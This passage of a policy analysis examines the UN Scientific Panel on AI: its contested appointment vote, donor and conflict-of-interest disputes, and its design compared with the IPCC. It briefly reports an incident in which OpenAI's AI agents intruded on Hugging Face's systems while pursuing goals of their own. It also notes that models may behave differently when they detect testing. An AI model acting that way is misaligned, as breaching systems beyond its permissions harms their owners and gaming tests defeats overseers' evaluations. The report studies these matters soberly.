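Eight days later the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. Russia, China and US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

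Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She said her government would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was concerned about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

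The complaint about overreach is hard to reconcile with the Panel's mandate, since the Panel cannot regulate or even recommend policy. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The United Nations has published the selection criteria and the number of applications, but its account of the process does not include a shortlist, the reviewers' assessments or the number of candidates whom governments nominated. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much a government's nomination affected a candidate's chances.

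Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Neznamov, Russia's nominee, and raised a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against him without also voting against the other 39, and abstaining was its most practical form of protest. A single vote helps protect independence by preventing governments from removing individual scientists they dislike, but it also makes it hard to address a well-founded objection to one person.

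### The disputes over donors and interests

At the Assembly briefing in June 2026, the European Union's representative asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The EU also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal discussions. Pakistan made a similar point about large technology companies.

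Ressa answered that the UN had chosen members for balance across disciplines, genders and regions, that they served as individuals, that they drafted collectively so anyone could challenge the wording, and that the Panel would keep engaging with every region. Collective drafting is a real protection, because one company's employee would have to get a slanted passage past 39 colleagues. But she did not mention any procedure for conflicts of interest, such as keeping members away from topics in which they have a stake.

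This matters because drafting starts in small groups. Bengio told the Assembly that members had ranked and chosen among seven working groups according to their expertise. If each member joined only one, the groups would have about six people each. An expert from an AI company might naturally choose the group closest to the company's business. All members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, but they already had two or three meetings a week and may not often have had time.

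A week after the Preliminary Report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They objected that the Panel had named its donors without giving amounts, conditions or the split between money and in-kind support, and that it had published no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture, but argued that the public should not have to take the Panel's independence on trust.

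The United Nations report supports them on both points. Its last page lists, with thanks, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but gives no figures. It says that without these donors the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The amounts matter because a donor the Panel could not do without has more potential influence than one that pays for a few extras. The resolution requires contributions to be public, and a list of names arguably meets only part of that requirement.

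Neither the UN nor the Panel appears to have replied directly to the article. The UN generally holds that members must disclose all relevant interests, and that disclosure and serving in a personal capacity help keep their advice impartial. The rules for experts on mission also cover conduct and accountability. None of this answers the criticism that nobody outside the UN can see the disclosures or what happens as a result of them.

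Other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest in different ways. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interest, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The critics wanted the Panel to publish full declarations, set up a committee that could exclude members from certain decisions, pool its donations and separate its scientific work from the secretariat.

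They addressed all four of these changes to governments and the UN Secretariat. But the Panel writes its own rules of procedure under the resolution, so it could probably adopt a rule on conflicts of interest without anyone's permission. Pooled funding would require the donors' agreement.

The critics disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received a grant from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear below the article, so readers can take them into account, which they cannot do for the ties of the Panel's members.

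A more serious allegation followed in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

The UN's documents neither confirm nor refute the alleged ties. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the four donors listed in the Preliminary Report, which gives no information about the donors' investments. The UN's page on the members lists nobody who works for either company. It names organisations that members lead or founded, including Bengio's research organisation LawZero and Ressa's news site Rappler, but not their funders. Neither document mentions a conflict of interest. If the UN has accepted that conflicts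 exist, keeping members' declarations private is harder to defend, although this would not show that a donor changed a finding.

The Panel's first brief, published four days before the Byline Times article, offers a limited test of whether such ties affected its work. It covered an incident, embarrassing for OpenAI, in which AI agents intruded on another organisation's systems. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticised the Panel for treating the incident mainly as a technical failure instead of concentrating on the company's conduct and liability. They again listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among their concerns.

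That reading is open to dispute. The passages they quote include one in which the Panel traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and another on civil liability. A panel that wanted to protect OpenAI would probably have chosen another subject for its first brief. Still, the emphasis on technical causes could reflect the evidence, the members' professional backgrounds or their outside interests. Without published declarations, readers have little basis for ruling out the influence of outside interests.

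## Scientific credibility and the IPCC comparison

An assessment has scientific credibility when other researchers have good reason to believe that competent people weighed the evidence by sound methods and were free to publish unwelcome results. Political legitimacy depends on how governments see the body behind the assessment. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments tend to accept institutions that respond to their priorities and represent countries in different circumstances. An assessment is useful to policymakers if it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time.

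These qualities can conflict. In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The draft summary included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures were useful for seeing where emissions were growing fastest, but several governments feared that others would use the groupings against them in climate negotiations and had the figures removed. The full report kept them, but far fewer people read it.

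### How the IPCC works

People often compare the Panel with the IPCC, as Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*. The two are built quite differently. The IPCC's members are governments, and the scientists who write its reports are unpaid volunteers. A full assessment typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The main steps are:

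1. The 195 member governments meet in a plenary, which sets the rules, the budget and the work programme. It also elects a bureau of scientists to lead the assessment.
2. Experts draft an outline of each report, and the plenary approves it. Governments therefore have the last word on which questions the authors will cover.
3. Governments and observer organisations, including scientific bodies, nominate authors. Members of the bureau choose among the nominees. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors.
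4. The authors assess the published research and send a first draft to outside experts. Experts and governments both comment on a second draft. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments, of which the 2021 report received more than 78,000.
5. Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus. Authors attend the meeting and can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report without debating each line.

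Authors also state how sure they are of their main findings. Their confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects the strength and consistency of the evidence. When they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In 2021 they judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run, and they had high confidence in that range. Readers with no training in climate science can use these terms to tell firm findings from tentative ones.

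### The 2010 review

Despite these procedures, the IPCC made a serious mistake in a 2007 report when it wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF and had no support in peer-reviewed research. After the error became public in 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, now part of the InterAcademy Partnership, to review the IPCC's procedures.

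The council judged the assessment process a success overall but found several weaknesses. Review editors needed to use their authority more firmly to make authors respond to comments. Some authors had assigned high confidence to statements that were too vague to test. Twenty-two years after its creation, the IPCC still had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors.

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Under the policy, someone who stands to gain from a finding has a conflict and may have to give up a role. A strongly held view does not count as a conflict, so people with firm opinions can take part as long as the author team has a balance of perspectives.

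Tucker and colleagues objected that the Panel's Preliminary Report gives most prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which are also the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They did not doubt those members' integrity. By the IPCC's standard, their objection concerns balance, and publishing members' financial interests would not address it.

The Panel differs from the IPCC at almost every step:

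| Step | IPCC | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 195 governments | 40 individual experts |
| Scope | Governments approve an outline | Members choose topics within the resolution's limits |
| Choice of authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate; the bureau selects | Experts apply; the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
| Review | Outside experts comment on two drafts, governments on the second | Members review one another's drafts; wider consultation planned after the first report |
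| Approval | Governments approve the summary line by line | The Panel decides |
| Confidence levels | Standard scales | No standard scale |
| Conflicts of interest | Declarations, with a committee and a written procedure | Declarations, but no published procedure for conflicts |
| Time | Five to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |

### The Panel's first publications

Members produced the Preliminary Report in four months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Some of their evidence was very recent, such as the finding that the makers of the Firefox browser had fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced AI models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The IPCC could not have used a figure that recent in its 2021 report, because it stopped accepting new research about six months before publication.

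The briefs come out faster still. The September brief on the OpenAI incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was published within months of the agents' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel released it as an "advance unedited version" so that it would appear while world leaders were in New York. Another brief, listed in November, covers the skills, data and institutions countries need to benefit from AI, according to the UN Innovation Network's library page *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

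Neither subject was among the examples of future briefs that the Panel gave in July, which included the environment and child safety. The Panel can evidently change its plans when something important happens, which an IPCC author team working from an approved outline cannot easily do, but it has not explained how it chooses subjects. Tucker and colleagues asked in October why the Panel had taken up this incident first. The later brief is easier to explain, because governments had put capacity-building at the top of their submissions to the Dialogue.

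The speed left little time for review. The Panel described the Preliminary Report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so most of that consultation was still to come. The report has several slips that outside reviewers would probably have caught. In the executive summary, the Panel wrote that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940 and the claim covers only the United States. For a sentence on the benefits of AI tools in schools, the Panel cited a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children computers. For a statement about fake images and video, it cited a paper on how AI models memorise computer code.

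None of these slips undermines a main finding. But the IPCC's glacier error also came from poor sourcing, and it damaged trust in a report that was mostly sound.

The Panel's treatment of disagreement has drawn more criticism. The Panel described its task as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements, but it presented the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and added that no member had to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues argued that this obscures dissent. They expect forty experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and they consider the Panel valuable because it can show where. They asked the Panel to explain what counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions, and to use standard terms for the strength of the evidence.

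They are right about disagreements among members, but the Panel did report disagreements in the research. It cited a study that found a 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, as well as Danish data that showed almost no effect. It gave economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also listed seven subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Readers still cannot tell which findings divided the members, or how many took each side.

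Bengio led an earlier assessment, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government commissioned in 2023. According to Pouget and colleagues, its interim version included a short dissent from Ireland's representative, who was concerned that the general tone was "excessively negative". Readers could see from the dissent who disagreed and why, which a general disclaimer would not have shown them.

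The September brief is more explicit about uncertainty. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, the Panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. It attributed the incident both to OpenAI's neglect of basic cybersecurity and to current training methods, which can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The press release is less careful in adding that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The IPCC's scales would have required a stated level of confidence in that claim.

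### The case for an IPCC-style body

The main argument for the IPCC's approach is that governments find it harder to dismiss a summary when their own officials have approved every line. Velasco and colleagues credit line-by-line approval with securing political support and note that IPCC assessments provided the scientific basis for the 2015 Paris Agreement. The process also educates officials, who spend years discussing the evidence with scientists and one another. The Panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly, but no diplomat has to work through the Panel's text.

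Consensus would be a risky rule for AI, though. The United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, voted against the Panel's membership. Under IPCC rules it would have a seat at the approval meeting, which might make it more willing to accept the findings. But it could also hold up any sentence it disliked, as could China or any other government. Approval has become harder even at the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

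The speed of AI development is another difficulty. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the Preliminary Report. An IPCC-length assessment that ended in 2026 would have begun before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The IPCC also writes shorter special reports, but its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming took two years from approved outline to publication. A slow assessment would better suit questions that take researchers years to answer, such as how AI affects employment or whether a law works, than a description of what the best models can do, which may be out of date within months.

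Companies also hold much of the evidence on AI, whereas climate researchers can use public records from weather stations and satellites. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel identified this as a weakness, but Tucker and colleagues pointed out that it then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, without explaining how it corrected for this. For example, the Panel cited a blog post by Google's chief executive for its statement that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code.

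An IPCC-style review would not solve this problem, because reviewers cannot check data that companies withhold. Pouget and colleagues suggested trusted intermediaries that would collect information from companies and remove or combine sensitive details before passing it on. Such intermediaries could work with either kind of panel, so companies' control of the evidence is not a strong reason to prefer one over the other.

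A deeper problem is that AI researchers have no measure as widely accepted as the temperature records that climate scientists use to check their forecasts of warming. A model may have memorised the answers to a test, or may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Many older tests are now too easy to separate a good model from a better one. Velasco and colleagues add that researchers have not yet agreed on what AI is or what effects it can have.

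Even the Panel's definition of AI systems, as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", was controversial. Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the definition appears neutral but is political because it leaves out the people who design and train these systems. Salvaggio acknowledged that the Panel traced harm mainly to design and deployment decisions elsewhere in the report.

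Because so much about AI is unsettled, governments would struggle to agree on a text line by line, and an agreed text might hide real scientific doubt. The same uncertainty makes the IPCC's confidence scales more useful for AI, because readers particularly need to know which claims are well supported. Outside review is also worth copying, and the Panel has time for at least one round, since an IPCC round usually lasts about eight weeks and the Panel has ten months between its first report and the next.

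Governments can also take part in review without a veto. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955, lets them supply data and comment on drafts but not approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement would work less well for AI, since radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. The Panel's remit covers AI's economic effects, so governments would probably press harder for changes. The Panel could still publish their comments and its replies, as the IPCC does, and leave the final wording to its members.

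### Two alternative designs

While governments were negotiating the resolution, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a compromise between expert control and IPCC-style approval. The proposal, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, combined a council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years, with a committee of 15 to 20 experts who had no direct ties to government or industry. The experts would draft the annual report, drawing on four working groups on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for sustainable development. Each group could include up to three people with industry ties.

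The council's powers over the report were the most original part. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote. Changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states if all of them voted. The council would also approve the finished report, preferably by consensus but by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

No single government could block a report under these rules, and readers could see who objected to what. The design is therefore faster than the IPCC's and more open about disagreement than the Panel's. But it protects scientists less in one important respect, because Oxford's council could overrule its experts if enough states agreed, while IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence in the full report. Letting states add footnotes but not amend the text would have avoided this problem, though governments might then have felt less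 committed to the result.

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues had instead proposed two separate assessments, arguing that no single body could be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once. The UN would run a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits on a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of the most advanced systems. The two bodies could share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other or adopt its conclusions.

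The ISC was one of three candidates to host the yearly report. Pouget and colleagues rated it strong on independence and global inclusiveness, mixed on its ability to withstand political and commercial disputes, and uncertain on competence. As a non-governmental body, it would bring less "geopolitical baggage" than an organisation of states. The OECD had more experience with such reports but was unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The third candidate, a network of government AI safety institutes, had technical expertise but few member countries.

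The ISC's main weakness was its funding, which often comes project by project, so the survival and independence of a yearly report might have depended on a few donors. Pouget and colleagues also doubted that the ISC would have as much leverage with AI companies as a body with closer ties to governments. They presented the ratings as a starting point for more detailed analysis.

The UN eventually created a yearly assessment controlled by scientists, much like one that an earlier proposal had assigned to another organisation. That proposal warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The Preliminary Report covers catastrophic risk prominently, so the first concern looks misplaced so far, but the second is harder to dismiss after the American vote. The report that Britain launched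 has continued under Bengio, with a new edition in 2026, and governments do not approve its text either.
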